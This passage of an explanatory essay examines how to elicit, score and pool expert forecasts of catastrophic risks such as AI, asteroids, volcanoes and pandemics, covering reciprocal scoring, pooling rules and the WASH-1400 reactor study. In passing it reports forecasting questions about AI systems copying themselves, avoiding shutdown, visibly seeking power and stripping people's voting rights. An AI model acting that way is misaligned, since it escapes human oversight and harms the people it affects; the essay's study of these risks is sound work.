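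The two groups with an incentive did almost equally well on the main measure, the error of each person's central estimate, scoring 0.53 and 0.52 standard deviations better than the control group's average. The control group's own median was 0.34 standard deviations better than that average, because a few very bad forecasters pulled the average down. On a second measure, which used the whole range of each forecast, the group predicting superforecasters did slightly worse than the group predicting reality. People in both groups spent a similar amount of time on the task.

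This is good evidence that reciprocal scoring makes people try harder, at least on questions about the next few weeks, but much weaker evidence for questions about 2100. The superforecasters on the panel were accurate about oil prices and temperatures, so people who tried to predict the panel's forecasts were also aiming for something close to the truth. Nobody knows whether a panel's views on extinction are similarly accurate.

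Critics can fairly say the method rewards conformity. An expert with an unusual but correct view loses points for stating it unless she expects others to share it. Karger, Monrad and colleagues answer that useful information tends to spread in a large group. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding some obscure article, the chance that all of them miss it is only about 0.5%. But this reply works only for facts that people can look up, not for unusual views that rest on judgment.

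The mathematical model in *Reciprocal Scoring* also excludes the most worrying case, in which forecasters share a mistake. It assumes that each forecaster has a separate piece of evidence that is right on average, so their errors cancel. If they have all read the same essays and made the same mistake, each one's best prediction of the others includes that mistake, and the score rewards it. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* says that agreement doesn't guarantee truth and may reflect shared misconceptions. *Mantic Monday 11/15* describes the method as depending on everyone expecting everyone else to aim for accuracy, but forecasters who meet that condition can still share a mistake.

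Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock therefore treat intersubjective scores as a "silver standard" that is credible only if it predicts real outcomes. They propose to pair each question about the world with one about other people's forecasts, and then check whether people who predict others well in one year are also more accurate about later events. They expect intersubjective forecasts to hold up better over long periods, but as of 2022 this was a conjecture. The XPT gives some reason for doubt because its superforecasters excelled mainly at predicting one another. For now, organisers can use these scores to reward effort and to check whether people understand the opposing side, but shouldn't use them to decide who is right about AI.

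### Early indicators

Another approach is to look for events in the next few years that should change people's estimates of the long-term risk. These **early indicators** differ from seeds, which test forecasters' calibration. Whether the Boston Red Sox win the World Series could be a seed, but as Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock note, people would learn nothing about AI from either result. A good indicator may also be a poor seed, because one rare event is hardly enough to score a forecaster on.

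Anyone who would become more worried about AI if a warning sign appeared must become less worried if it doesn't. Suppose someone puts the probability of extinction by AI at 1%. She thinks there is a 10% chance that some warning sign appears by 2030, and that it would raise her estimate to 5%. If it doesn't appear, her estimate must fall to (1% − 0.1 × 5%) ÷ 0.9, or about 0.56%, because the two possible estimates, weighted by their probabilities, must average out to the 1% she believes now.

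#### The 2023 adversarial collaboration

The follow-up to the XPT that Karger described was also a search for such indicators. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it in April and May 2023 with 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people concerned about AI. The concerned participants were experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in effective altruism. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. The sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 moved from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's from 25% to 20%. Many participants said they had changed their minds for reasons other than the arguments.

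Participants looked for **cruxes**, questions whose answers would change their views the most, preferably by 2030. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The sceptics distrusted theoretical arguments but said they would respond to a demonstration, while the concerned group would be reassured by several years without one. But participants expected the answer to one of the top questions to close only about 5% of the gap between the groups, or 1.2 of 22.7 percentage points for the median pair.

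The economic effects of AI and progress in many of its abilities were weak cruxes, which is a problem for testing AI experts mainly on benchmarks. Both groups expected very capable AI by 2100 but disagreed about what would happen next. The concerned group's median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450, so a few years of events may barely distinguish between their views.

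The most informative questions for the concerned group were about alignment, while those for the sceptics were about lethal technologies and AI systems that visibly seek power. Both groups also gave a lot of weight to whether their own peers would change their minds. That may be reasonable deference to people with similar knowledge, but it means that a group's estimates can move together without any new evidence about AI, and that a larger group doesn't provide proportionally more independent evidence.

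#### Conditional trees

In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) used interviews to find better indicators. They asked 21 experts and three superforecasters which events would substantially change their estimates of the probability of extinction by AI, then wrote 75 precise questions based on the answers. Eight superforecasters judged how likely each event was and how much it would change their own estimates. McCaslin and colleagues compared the expected change with the change expected from learning for certain whether AI would cause extinction by 2100.

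By this measure, questions from the interviews that resolve by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting sites. Nine of the 13 interview questions in the comparison scored higher than all ten from the sites. The popular question of when machines will match human intelligence scored 0.14% of the oracle's value, compared with 1.68% for a question about revenue from deep learning.

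The highest score, 6.34%, went to a question about AI causing large-scale deaths that the authorities fail to deal with. The second highest, 3.55%, went to one about AI systems taking away people's rights by 2030, for example by preventing at least 5% of a country's voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election. An event that is itself a disaster is a poor early warning, and the more likely result, that nothing happens, changes people's minds only slightly. Among these questions, the ones that would change people's minds most tend to be about events that are too rare or happen too late to test anyone's forecasts.

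The comparison is based on unusually difficult judgments that eight people, who were relatively sceptical of AI risk, made quickly. It also relies on their predictions of how much they would change their estimates. Researchers can start checking those predictions when the questions begin to resolve in 2030.

### A seed set for a four-hazard panel

No single kind of calibration question is close enough to an AI catastrophe, so a defensible panel needs several kinds, each used for a limited purpose. Specialists answer 10 to 15 questions in their own field, and everyone answers the same 40 questions about rare events in simulated worlds.

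| Seeds | Number | Form of answer | What the scores can inform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroids: objects over 140 m that surveys find next year; number that pass closer than the Moon | 10 | 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles | Frequency of impacts |
| Volcanoes: sulphate spikes in an unpublished ice core; eruptions of magnitude 4 or more in three years | 10 | Quantiles | Frequency of eruptions |
| Pandemics: infections in a laboratory register; international health emergencies in three years | 10 | Quantiles | Frequency of outbreaks and accidental releases |
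| AI: five on abilities, five on how widely organisations use AI, five on dangerous behaviour in large-scale tests | 15 | Quantiles | Pace of progress and the early steps towards harm |
| Rare events in simulated worlds | 40 | One probability each | Whether a person's small probabilities are generally too high or too low |

The simulated events should have true chances between about 1 in 50 and 1 in 10,000. A million replays would measure even the rarest of these to within about 20%. Each expert estimate can then be compared with a measured chance rather than a single outcome, so 40 questions are enough where thousands would otherwise be needed. If an expert's answers are typically off by a factor of ten in either direction and the errors are independent, their average over 40 questions will still reveal any consistent bias larger than a factor of about two.

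The organisers should score these 40 answers with the log score, announce the floor for very small probabilities in advance, and keep the results separate from the quantile scores. They should also score a no-change forecast and a simple trend on every field question, since an expert who can't beat those hasn't shown much expertise. Having five AI questions of each kind reduces the risk that one surprise about the pace of progress decides everyone's score, but doesn't eliminate it, so the organisers should count related questions as fewer than 15 when they calculate calibration.

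Alongside the seed questions, the panellists should answer questions about four or five early indicators chosen by both sceptics and concerned experts, and say in advance how each result would change their estimate of AI risk. The answers to these extra questions don't affect anyone's score at first. In 2030, the organisers can check whether the panellists changed their estimates as they said they would.

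None of these scores should give any extra weight to an expert's answer about the last step towards an AI catastrophe, which is whether systems with wide control would use that control to kill people.

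## Pooling experts who disagree by orders of magnitude

Seed questions can show whose judgment deserves more weight on the early steps towards a catastrophe, but the organisers still have to combine everyone's answers about the catastrophe itself. The method they use hardly matters when experts roughly agree, but in the XPT they were far from agreement. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* converts each participant's chance of extinction by 2100 into a yearly probability. For extinction by AI, the 95th percentile of these yearly probabilities was 489,000 times the 5th, even without the seven people who answered zero.

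### The main pooling rules

The **arithmetic mean**, also called the linear pool, is the sum of the probabilities divided by the number of experts. The **median** is the middle answer when the answers are ranked by size. To get the **geometric mean of odds**, the organisers turn each probability p into odds, p ÷ (1 − p), multiply the n odds together, take the nth root and turn the result back into a probability. For probabilities below about 1%, this is almost the same as the geometric mean of the probabilities.

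The **logarithmic pool** extends the geometric mean of odds to questions with more than two outcomes. It gives an outcome x the probability

c × p₁(x)^w₁ × p₂(x)^w₂ × … × pₙ(x)^wₙ,

where the weights w add up to 1 and the constant c makes the probabilities of all outcomes add up to 1. With two outcomes and equal weights, the two rules are identical.

Suppose one expert gives a catastrophe a 10% chance, another gives it 1%, and a third gives a much lower figure:

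| Third expert's answer | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.67% | 1% | 0.48% |
| 1 in a billion | 3.67% | 1% | 0.01% |
| 0 | 3.67% | 1% | 0 |

The mean barely depends on how low the low answers are, but it is very sensitive to high ones. If the first expert said 50% instead of 10%, the mean would rise to 17%. In the first row of the table, the same change would only double the geometric mean of odds, to about 1%, and would not change the median.

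### Shared and private evidence

The mean of the experts' probabilities is exactly right when one expert's probability is correct, the others add nothing, and nobody can tell which expert is the good one. This is Mennen's main positive argument for the mean in *Average probabilities, not log odds*. If 10% and 0.1% are equally likely to be the correct figure, the probability of the event is ½ × 10% + ½ × 0.1%, or 5.05%. Genest and Schervish (1985), in *Modeling Expert Judgments for Bayesian Updating*, instead derive a weighted mean from Bayes' theorem, for a decision-maker who specifies only the average of the answers she expects from the experts and requires her formula to meet a consistency condition.

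In *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, Dietrich and List (2014) argue that the arithmetic mean has a "procedural" justification, roughly that it gives everyone a fair say, but not an "epistemic" one, as a way of getting at the truth. They argue that geometric pooling suits experts who have seen the same evidence but interpret it differently. Experts with private evidence need a multiplicative rule, which combines what each of them has learned.

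In an example from Mennen, two experts start by giving a claim a 50% probability. Each then finds separate evidence against it and drops to 25%. Each piece of evidence shifts the odds by a factor of three, so together they shift them by a factor of nine, and the right answer is 10%. If both experts had started at 10% and risen to 25%, the right answer would be 50%. The mean, the median and the geometric mean of odds all give 25% in both cases, because both experts said 25%.

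Multiplying the experts' updates can give a badly wrong answer when they rest on the same evidence. Suppose ten experts start at 1% and all read the same persuasive essay, which triples their odds and brings each of them to about 3%. The correct pooled figure is also about 3%. A rule that treated the essay as ten independent pieces of evidence would multiply the odds by 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, and give a probability of 99.8%.

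The XPT's participants exchanged arguments for four months, so most of their evidence was shared and a multiplicative rule would be badly wrong. Choosing between the mean and the geometric mean is harder. If the dispute is about which of two views of advanced AI is true, and each expert answers as though their own view were certain, the mean is right. But a careful sceptic who says 0.1% may already have allowed for a small chance that the worried side is correct, in which case averaging her answer with theirs counts that chance twice.

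According to commenters under Mennen's essay, the median and the average of log odds (equivalent to the geometric mean of odds) consistently outperformed the mean on single yes-or-no questions at the forecasting site Metaculus. One commenter's simulation suggests why. In it, experts watch the same stream of evidence but stop at different times. Those who watch longest tend to end up closest to 0 or 1, so a rule that responds strongly to extreme answers in effect gives more weight to the best-informed experts.

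That simulation starts everyone at 50%, but many people would start far lower for extinction. In Mennen's counterexample, one expert gives every possible sequence of 20 coin flips the same chance, about 1 in a million, while another gives one particular sequence a 10% chance. The second expert is the one claiming special knowledge. No pooling rule can settle whether a very low answer on AI reflects knowledge or just the starting point, which is a large part of what the two sides disagree about.

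### Updating before or after pooling

The best-known formal argument for the logarithmic pool is that it has a property called **external Bayesianity**. A rule has this property if pooling the experts' probabilities and then updating on new evidence gives the same result as letting each expert update and then pooling. *Characterization of Externally Bayesian Pooling Operators* (Genest, McConway and Schervish, 1986) credits the term to Albert Madansky. Genest proved in *A Characterization Theorem* that, under certain regularity conditions, the logarithmic pool is the only rule with this property, provided the experts agree on how strongly the evidence bears on the question.

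One expert might put the probability of an AI catastrophe at 10% and another at 0.1%. If they see a warning sign that both consider ten times as likely when a catastrophe is coming as when it isn't, both multiply their odds by ten.

| Order | Geometric mean of odds | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Pool, then update | 1.04%, then 9.5% | 5.05%, then 34.7% |
| Update, then pool | 52.6% and 0.99%, then 9.5% | 52.6% and 0.99%, then 26.8% |

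The mean gives two different answers because only one order of pooling and updating counts the warning sign as evidence about which expert is right. The worried expert thought the sign almost twice as likely to appear as the sceptic did, so its appearance is evidence that she has the better picture of the world. Updating the pooled 5.05% takes that into account and in effect raises her weight from 50% to 65%. Letting each expert update and then averaging with equal weights ignores it. Anyone who uses the mean because they think one expert is right, but don't know which, should therefore adjust the weights as evidence comes in, and the two orders will then agree.

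External Bayesianity guarantees only that pooling and updating give the same result in either order. That result can still be wrong, as the geometric mean was for the two experts at 25%. One commenter on Mennen's essay went further and called averaging log odds "exactly a Bayesian update", but Mennen objected that the two are different kinds of operation, because an update needs evidence and an average involves none.

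The condition that people agree on the strength of the evidence also fails where it would matter most. In the 2023 collaboration, the sceptics and the concerned group named different events that would change their minds. People who would draw different lessons from the same event don't share a likelihood, as statisticians call the agreed strength of the evidence, so the theorem doesn't apply to them. In *Learning and pooling, pooling and learning*, Stewart and Quintana ask the related question of whether the order of pooling and updating still makes no difference when people revise their opinions by a method other than standard Bayesian updating.

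### Zeros

A single answer of zero, with any weight above zero, makes a logarithmic pool zero whatever the other experts think. In the XPT, seven of the 163 answers on extinction by AI were exactly zero, six of them from superforecasters. Nine of the 159 answers on extinction from natural causes were also exactly zero. The analysis of the data leaves these answers out, on the grounds that nobody can be infinitely confident and that the participants probably meant a very small number.

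Leaving out the zeros biases the pooled estimate upward, because it removes only the most optimistic people. The mean and the median hardly change, and restoring the zeros lowers the mean for AI by 4%. For the geometric mean, organisers have to replace each zero with some small number, and the result depends on the number they choose. The published geometric mean for AI is 0.00548% a year. Replacing the zeros with one in a billion a year lowers it to about 0.0034%, and replacing them with one in a quadrillion (a thousand million million) lowers it to 0.0019%.

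The ratio between hazards is much less sensitive to how zeros are handled. Without the zeros, the geometric mean for AI is 117 times that for natural causes. With the two replacements, it is about 104 and 125 times, because both hazards received a similar share of zeros and so their pooled estimates fall together. Even so, it's better to set a minimum answer in advance, as with the log score, than to choose a replacement after seeing the data.

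### What the rules do to the XPT's answers

These are the yearly chances of extinction from 2023 to 2100, pooled across experts and superforecasters, excluding forecasts of zero. Natural causes here exclude pathogens.

| Rule | AI | Natural causes | AI ÷ natural |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.0129% (1 in 7,800) | 6.41 in 10 million (1 in 1.6 million) | about 200 |
| Mean | 0.120% (1 in 830) | 0.00840% (1 in 11,900) | 14 |
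| Geometric mean | 0.00548% (1 in 18,000) | 4.69 in 10 million (1 in 2.1 million) | 117 |

The choice of pooling rule changes the AI figure by a factor of 22 and the natural-hazard figure by a factor of 179. The same answers can therefore imply that AI is 14 times or 200 times as likely as natural hazards to end humanity, depending on the rule. But the ratio of the AI figure to the nuclear weapons figure stays between about 6 and 10 under all three rules.

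Using the mean shrinks the AI-to-natural ratio because a few very high answers dominate it, and they raise the small mean for natural causes by a far larger proportion than the mean for AI. The published figures show that one person supplied 70% of the total for natural causes. That person's answer was 0.885% a year, equivalent to a 50% chance of extinction by 2100, and the 150 answers above zero summed to 1.26% (150 × 0.00840%). Without that answer, the mean for natural causes drops to about 0.0025% and the ratio rises from 14 to 48. The highest answer on AI, equivalent to about 92% by 2100, supplies only 17% of the total for AI.

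Using the median has risks too. If 40 of 100 experts put the probability of a catastrophe at 20% and the other 60 put it at 0.01%, the median is 0.01%, and a government that relied on it would plan as though the 40 didn't exist. The mean is about 8%. Expected deaths are proportional to probability, so someone deciding how much to spend has good reason to care about a large minority with high estimates. In the XPT's natural-hazard figures, though, the minority was only one person.

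Pooling each hazard separately also makes the results hard to add up. Under the mean, AI, nuclear weapons and natural causes together come to 90% of the panel's figure for extinction from any cause. Under the median they come to 50%, and under the geometric mean 48%. Some of the total should be missing because the tournament didn't ask about pathogens, but the missing share shouldn't range from 10% to 52% depending on the pooling method.

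Much of the difference comes from the pooling rules themselves. Suppose one expert gives AI 10% and pandemics 0.1%, another gives the reverse, and the two catastrophes can't both happen. Both experts then put the chance of one or the other at 10.1%. The geometric mean of odds gives each hazard about 1%, for a total of about 2%. But if the organisers ask only about the combined event, it gives 10.1%. The arithmetic mean gives 10.1% in both cases. Mennen considers this kind of inconsistency a decisive objection to averaging log odds. *A Bayesian Aggregation Paradox* attributes it to merging outcomes, which also causes problems for Bayesian updating. Organisers who use a logarithmic pool need to fix the list of hazards beforehand, because splitting pandemics into natural and engineered ones could move them down the ranking without any expert changing their mind.

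### A check against the record

The panel's figures for natural causes can be checked against outside evidence. The genus *Homo* has survived for two million years, so a natural extinction risk above 1 in 870,000 a year is unlikely. The panel's mean is **about 73 times that limit**, while its median is a little over half of it and its geometric mean about two fifths.

The panel's mean even exceeds 1 in 14,000, the limit that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues call "almost guaranteed" and base only on the 200,000 years our species has survived. If the true risk had been as high as the mean, our chance of surviving that long would have been about 1 in 20 million. The limit also covers natural diseases, which the panel's figure leaves out, so the real excess is somewhat larger.

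Two details slightly weaken this objection to the mean, but neither overcomes it. First, the XPT counted a fall below 5,000 people as extinction, and our ancestors could have recovered from such a fall. Second, averaging the answers for 2100 before converting to a yearly rate gives about 1 in 15,000, which is just inside the most cautious limit but still nearly 60 times the usual one. The median is essentially the same in either order.

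Passing the test is weak evidence that the median is accurate, because the test sets only an upper limit, and a panel that unanimously answered zero would also pass.

#### Whether this discredits the mean for AI

A commenter on Mennen's essay gives an example much like the natural-hazard case. Nine people put the chance of winning a lottery at 1 in 100 million, and a tenth puts it at 1 in 10. The mean is 1 in 100, which would make the tickets a bargain. Another commenter replies with an example that uses the same numbers, but in which the outlier should be believed. Ten people estimate the chance of catching, within a year, a virus that contains a certain genetic sequence. Nine work from the length of the sequence and say 1 in 100 million. The tenth looks the sequence up, finds it in every known variant of the virus that causes Covid-19, and says 1 in 10.

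Natural extinction is like the lottery, because humanity's survival record gives us independent grounds for thinking the high answer is wrong. We have no such record for AI, and Snyder-Beattie and colleagues say their guarantee doesn't extend to risks our ancestors never faced. A high answer on AI could be mistaken, like the lottery player's, or well informed, like the virus expert's, so the failed check doesn't show that 0.120% a year is too high for AI.

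It should still lower our confidence in that figure, because the same panel supplied both. At least one in twenty of the non-zero answers on natural causes (seven or eight people) were above even the 1 in 14,000 limit. Some of these participants may have misread the question, mistyped a percentage or had no feel for small numbers, and these errors would also affect their answers on AI.

The individual answers would allow a better test. An analyst could remove everyone whose answer on natural causes exceeds the 1 in 14,000 limit, then recalculate the mean for AI. If the mean fell to a fraction of its value, most of it must have come from people who were badly wrong on a question we can check. If it barely moved, the high answers on AI would at least come from people who can reason about small probabilities. The published summary figures don't show which would happen.

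### One panel or several

Each ratio so far compares answers from a single panel. Ratios can mislead when each risk is estimated by its own specialists, such as AI researchers for AI, astronomers for asteroids and epidemiologists for pandemics. The table illustrates this with the XPT's medians for extinction by AI and by nuclear weapons, giving the ratio of AI risk to nuclear risk for each combination of respondents.

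| | Nuclear figure from superforecasters (0.074%) | Nuclear figure from specialists (0.55%) |
|---|---|---|
| AI figure from superforecasters (0.38%) | 5.1 | 0.7 |
| AI figure from AI experts (3%) | 41 | 5.5 |

The ratio is about five when the same group answers both questions. When different groups answer them, it can be 41 or slightly below one, even though the participants' beliefs are the same in all four combinations.

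Some participants tend to give high or low figures for every hazard, but this tendency cancels in ratios between the same people's answers. If the organisers use the geometric mean, they get the same ratio whether they divide each person's answers first or pool first, as long as the same people answered both questions. The order does change the result with the arithmetic mean, which is another reason why one very alarmed participant can distort the ratio.

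The cancellation is only partial, because dividing by someone's asteroid answer doesn't remove a bias specific to AI, such as alarm that comes from belonging to a movement that regards AI as the main danger.

A single panel also has to answer questions that most of its members know little about. Among XPT participants, the 95th percentile estimate for natural extinction was 66,500 times the 5th. Volcanologists' interval for the return period of super-eruptions spans only a factor of nine. The comparison isn't quite fair, because extinction is much harder to judge than an eruption rate, but the size of the XPT spread suggests that many participants were guessing about matters with published evidence.

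Separate panels solve that problem but create another, because people enter different fields for different reasons. Many people study AI risk because they already think it is large, while an astronomer may track asteroids because she finds them interesting. If so, a comparison between the two panels would partly reflect why their members chose their fields. Similarly, one commenter on the XPT suspected that experts willing to spend months on the tournament were unusually open to unorthodox ideas, and therefore to high estimates. He suggested testing the participants' personalities and recruiting a comparison group of equally busy academics from unrelated fields.

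A better design combines the two approaches. Specialists supply the quantities they know, such as eruption rates or the number of laboratory escapes, and a common panel reads their estimates and judges how many people would die from each hazard. The specialists should also answer the final question for all four hazards. If AI researchers gave higher figures than everyone else for asteroids as well as AI, that would suggest a general tendency to give high figures. If they did so only for AI, it would suggest knowledge or bias specific to that subject. The 40 questions about simulated worlds also help, because they show directly who tends to overestimate small probabilities.

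### Why more experts may add little

Averaging over many people reduces error only as far as their errors are independent. If n experts are equally reliable and every pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, their average is as accurate as the average of

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent experts. With a correlation of 0.3, the XPT's 29 AI experts would be worth about three independent ones, and a thousand would still be worth only 3.3. Nobody has measured the correlation for extinction forecasts, and nobody can until the answers are known. But the experts have read many of the same books and each other's estimates, so it's unlikely to be small.

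This is one reason to distrust the narrow intervals around survey medians. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of the XPT results compared the ends of the XPT's 95% intervals for the total risk of extinction by 2100. The top was only about twice the bottom for superforecasters, three times for specialists and five times for experts on existential risk in general. But across the whole panel's individual answers, expressed as yearly rates, the 95th percentile was 67,600 times the 5th.

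Both sets of figures can be right because they describe different things. The interval shows how much the median might change if the organisers recruited another group of the same kind. With 88 answers, it runs roughly from the 35th lowest to the 54th, so the answers at either end don't affect it. Another commenter pointed out that rounding makes it even narrower, since many people choose the same convenient number. Recruiting a hundred times as many participants would make the interval about ten times narrower, even if nobody had learned anything about AI. The interval also leaves out each forecaster's own uncertainty and any mistake they all share.

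Pooling helps on ordinary questions. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the XPT's median forecast beat individual participants, which is good evidence that pooling removes individual errors. But that finding comes from questions that have already resolved, so it can't show how much error the participants share in their forecasts of extinction.

### When to leave the groups apart

Sometimes almost nobody believes the pooled figure. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) cites the 2023 collaboration, in which the sceptics gave 0.1% and the concerned group gave 25%. Lohn writes that both groups may claim to be trustworthy, but they can't both be correct. The mean of the two figures is 12.6%, and the geometric mean of odds gives 1.8%.

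Such a pool depends heavily on who was in the room. Suppose everyone in each camp gives the camp's own figure, and the 22 places go to the two camps in slightly different proportions:

| Panel | Median | Mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 sceptics, 10 concerned | 0.1% | 11.4% | 1.4% |
| 10 sceptics, 12 concerned | 25% | 13.7% | 2.3% |

Changing two panel members moves the median by a factor of 250. A few extreme answers barely affect the median, but when a panel splits into two groups of about equal size, it is the most sensitive of the three pooling methods to small changes in membership. The organisers of the 2023 project chose the size of each group, so the split is not evidence of how common either view is among experts.

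Separate figures make sense when the answers cluster around different values, the groups give different reasons, and a small change in recruitment would move the pooled figure a long way. A wide spread alone doesn't justify them. If the answers run smoothly from low to high, any dividing line is arbitrary, and a pooled figure with its percentiles describes them better. A lone answer of 50% for natural extinction isn't a group either, and the organisers should ask that person for reasons and correct the answer if it was a mistake.

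Organisers can group experts by their answer to an earlier question, and choose that question in advance to avoid dividing the groups to suit themselves. For AI, the obvious question is whether systems with wide control would use it to kill people. Some of the gap may then turn out to be a matter of wording, since Lohn suspects that imprecise terms cause part of the disagreement. For asteroids, everyone accepts roughly the same impact rate, so there will usually be no need to divide the experts.

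A government that needs a single number can combine the two camps' estimates, but it has to state how likely it thinks each camp is to be right. If w is the chance that the concerned group is right, the combined probability is w × 25% + (1 − w) × 0.1%. That gives 2.6% when w is 10% and 12.6% when w is 50%. Taking an equal-weighted average sets w at 50% without any argument for that value.

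## Reporting the comparison and judging whether to rely on it

Once organisers have chosen a pooled figure, or one for each camp, they still have to publish it beside figures based on very different evidence. The US government published a comparison of this kind in 1975 and withdrew its support for part of it a little over three years later.

### The Reactor Safety Study

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American nuclear power plants, published the comparison in its *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), usually known as WASH-1400. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, led about 60 people on the study for three years. No American commercial reactor had melted its core, so the team had no accidents to count. They drew event trees, as the Montserrat team did, and also fault trees. A fault tree starts from a fault, such as a failed cooling system, and works back to the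 broken pumps, stuck valves and human errors that could cause it. The team used the failure rates of the parts to calculate that a given reactor had a 1 in 20,000 chance of melting its core each year.

The study's executive summary put reactors on the same charts as other hazards. For 100 reactors, it put the yearly chance of an accident killing at least 1,000 people at 1 in 1,000,000, the same as for a meteorite hitting an American population centre. The chance of a hurricane killing that many people was 1 in 25. The charts gave the reactor probabilities an uncertainty of a factor of five in either direction.

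The reactor figure counted only people who died soon after the accident, because comparable data on delayed deaths didn't exist for the other hazards. The same summary also estimates that an accident with a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000,000 per reactor would cause about 170 cancers a year for a few decades, or several thousand in all. With 100 reactors, the yearly chance of such an accident is 1 in 10,000. If even a quarter of those cancers were fatal, the probability of an accident that eventually killed 1,000 people would be about a hundred times the one used in the comparison with meteorites.

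The estimate was also far lower than operating experience alone could support. American plants had run for about 200 reactor-years without a core melt, and by the 3/n rule that record excludes only rates above about 1 in 70 per reactor-year. The estimate of 1 in 20,000 was about 300 times lower, and that difference came from the model.

In 1977 the NRC set up a review under the physicist Harold Lewis. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) wrote that they could not tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low, but they believed the error bounds were "greatly understated". They blamed thin data, poor statistics and the study's handling of common-cause failures, in which one event disables several safeguards. For example, if a pump and its backup each fail once in 1,000 attempts and the failures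 are independent, both fail once in a million attempts. But if one in 20 of each pump's failures comes from something that stops both, such as a fire, both fail about once in 20,000 attempts.

Some errors overstated the risk. For instance, the study gave no credit to operators who improvise their way out of trouble, and the reviewers could not weigh that against the common-cause problem. They also found the calculations too hard to follow for outsiders to check properly, and called the executive summary a poor description of the report. The Electric Power Research Institute, the utilities' research body, disagreed with the reviewers about the numbers. It argued in *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study* that the study's risk estimates were at worst too low by a factor of less than four, and were more likely too high.

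The NRC sided with the reviewers. In a statement its chairman sent to Congress (Hendrie, 1979), it withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary and said it no longer regarded the estimate of overall risk as reliable. Staff could still use the method to compare designs or rank accident sequences where the data allowed. But anyone who compared the overall results with other hazards had to show the wide uncertainty and mention how hard it is to be confident in estimates far below anything experience supports.

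Ten weeks later, the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. American plants had completed a few hundred reactor-years by then, so at the study's rate, the chance of such an accident was roughly 2%. One accident can't show that the rate was wrong, and since nobody died at the time, it hardly tests the estimates of deaths. The study's ranking of the paths to an accident turned out to be more useful than its estimate of their total probability. The accident began with a routine disturbance, a stuck valve and operators' mistakes, and WASH-1400 had picked out disturbances, small leaks and human error as important contributors to the risk. Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC's priorities didn't reflect those findings.

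A wider range would have invalidated some of the comparisons but not others. If the uncertainty had been a factor of 100 in either direction, the reactor figure could have been anywhere from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 million. Nobody could then have ranked reactors against meteorites, but hurricanes would still have been far more likely to kill 1,000 people. Similarly, the range for AI has to account for whatever the model leaves out, and differences between hazards don't mean much unless they are larger than that range.

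The NRC handled its next large study differently. It published a draft in 1987, changed both the analysis and the report substantially after comments, and put a second draft through two peer reviews.

### An official assessment that includes AI

In 2022 Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which requires the Department of Homeland Security and the Federal Emergency Management Agency to assess the risk of global catastrophe in the next 30 years. RAND, a research organisation that works for the government, wrote the resulting *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (2024), which covers AI, asteroids and comets, severe pandemics, supervolcanoes, nuclear war, and sudden and severe climate change.

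The RAND assessment estimates likelihood and consequences only where its authors thought this feasible, and it has a section called "Why We Do Not Focus on Probabilities". For each hazard, it also describes the causes, the uncertainties, and whether the risk is likely to change over the next decade. Overall, it finds that global catastrophic risk has been rising and will probably keep rising, while the risks from asteroids and supervolcanoes should stay constant. According to *Evaluación global de riesgos catastróficos*, a summary from Argentina's defence university, the authors found that the quality of understanding varies widely between hazards and advised the government to make plans where that understanding is adequate.

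This avoids the false precision of WASH-1400, but knowing whether each risk is rising or falling isn't enough to rank the hazards. A risk that doubles from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 50,000 is still far smaller than a steady risk of 1 in 1,000. The legal definition of global catastrophic risk, as quoted by Pielke (2024) in *Global Existential Risks*, also makes comparison difficult. It covers events serious enough to "significantly harm or set back human civilization" on a global scale, but it doesn't specify a number of deaths, so a figure for such an event can't go in a table of catastrophes that kill a tenth of humanity.

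### Ranges and confidence grades

The simplest way to show that evidence is weak is to give a range. Rowe and Beard (2018), in *Probabilities, Methodologies and the Evidence Base in Existential Risk Assessments*, cite an estimate by Barrett and colleagues that put the yearly chance of an accidental nuclear war between the United States and Russia between 0.001% and 7%, with 90% confidence. They warn that officials and journalists tend to reduce a range to its midpoint, or to conclude that a risk so poorly understood can be ignored. In their view, an upper end of 7% is itself a reason to pay attention. That is reasonable, but judging hazards only by the upper end would favour whichever hazard people had studied least.

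Rowe and Beard also recommend the system of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which gives a likelihood and a separate grade of confidence. In its 2013 report, the panel judged that 1983–2012 was "likely" the warmest 30-year period in the Northern Hemisphere for 1,400 years, with "medium confidence". "Likely" means a probability of at least 66%, while the confidence grade reflects how much evidence there is and how far experts agree about it. The confidence grades would suit a comparison of AI with asteroids well, but these hazards need numerical probabilities instead of the likelihood terms. The panel's lowest term, "exceptionally unlikely", covers everything from 0 to 1%, so it wouldn't distinguish a chance of 1 in 200 from one of 1 in a million.

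Grading evidence is a matter of judgment too. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, reviewed 67 published estimates and graded the methods behind them. Two of the three had graded similar methods in the 2018 paper, and some of the grades changed a good deal:

| Method | Rigour, 2018 | Rigour, 2020 | Handling of uncertainty, 2018 | Handling of uncertainty, 2020 |
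|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extrapolation from past records | High | Low | Low | Low |
| One person's judgment | Low | Low to medium | High | Very low |
| Simple average of a survey | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Weighting experts by past accuracy | High | Low to medium | High | Low |
| Structured discussion among experts | High | Medium to high | High | Medium |

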